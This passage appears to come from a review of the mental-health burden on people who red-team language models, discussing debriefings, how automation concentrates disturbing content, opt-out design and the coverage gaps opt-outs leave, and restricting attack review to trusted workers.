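Pendse and colleagues suggest that red-teamers, like therapists, see each difficult case as part of a larger effort to help people. They also suggest giving red-teamers a variety of projects, as social work experts recommend for caseloads. Some conflict photographers take a more cautious approach. They treat disturbing images like radiation, which does more damage as the dose increases, and learn their own warning signs, such as drinking more or missing deadlines. Some newsrooms have a staff member who knows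 the culture and can direct people to help.

The paper doesn't test any of these proposals on red-teamers. Most are cheap enough for a company to try. It could, for example, randomly assign half its red-teamers to a 15-minute debriefing after each session and compare the two groups' sleep and mood after three months.

### Automation as protection

Automation could protect testers by reducing how much they read, but it can also leave them with the worst material. *Locating Risk* (2025) notes that as software takes over routine annotation, people increasingly get the complex and sensitive work. Pendse and colleagues similarly expect human red-teamers to handle the fringe material that automated tools don't cover well.

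Software that removes most harmless replies can make an annotator's job much worse or slightly better, depending on how the company uses the time saved. Suppose an annotator reads 100 replies a day, ten of them disturbing, and the software raises the disturbing share to 60%. If the annotator still reads 100 replies a day, they see 60 disturbing ones. If the company cuts the daily number to 15, they see nine.

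People also have to check the automated results and train the tools. Feffer and colleagues used software to write and score their attacks, but still read stories of murder, abuse and self-harm when they reviewed a selection of the results. A red-teamer in China described a chicken-and-egg problem to Ren and colleagues, because people have to label harmful content to train the tools meant to spare them that work. Software also doesn't remove the legal barriers to testing for child abuse images.

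### Can people opt out without leaving a gap?

An opt-out protects people only if they can afford to use it. Someone paid by the conversation loses money each time they skip one, unless the organiser pays them anyway or has other work ready. *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025), a study of how to warn crowdworkers about risky tasks, notes that these workers often lack a human resources department or mental health support and have little recourse after a task harms them.

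Opt-outs can also create gaps that don't show up in the totals. Suppose 20 testers are each due to hold ten conversations about self-harm, and eight choose another topic instead. The organisers still get the number of conversations they paid for, but they have 120 about self-harm instead of 200. If they count conversations by topic, they can offer the missing 80 to willing testers or bring in specialists, without having to ask anyone why they declined.

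Some testers who refuse a task may accept a different version of it. In Deng and colleagues' study, participants were more willing to write harmful prompts for a fictional character than for a persona based on themselves. One said that writing "I" "felt too close". An organiser could offer invented characters, ready-made prompts or a reviewing role before treating someone's refusal as final. Deng and colleagues warn that prompts written for a fictional character may be less like what real users write, so somebody with relevant experience should check them.

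Other protections directly limit who takes part. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* explains that Anthropic thought reading other people's attacks could be riskier than writing them, so it assigned reviews only to a small group of workers it knew better. This made the reviewers easier to look after, but it meant that fewer kinds of people judged whether an attack had worked. Anthropic could have supported a larger group in the same way, but it would have cost more.

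The hardest case is when the people who opt out are the ones with the knowledge the test needs. If three of the eight testers who decline to work on self-harm have experienced it themselves, other people can take over their 30 conversations, but the test still loses their experience. The organisers could ask whether any of the three would advise on the test in general terms, without reading or writing anything harmful. If all three say no, the organisers should accept that and record the gap.
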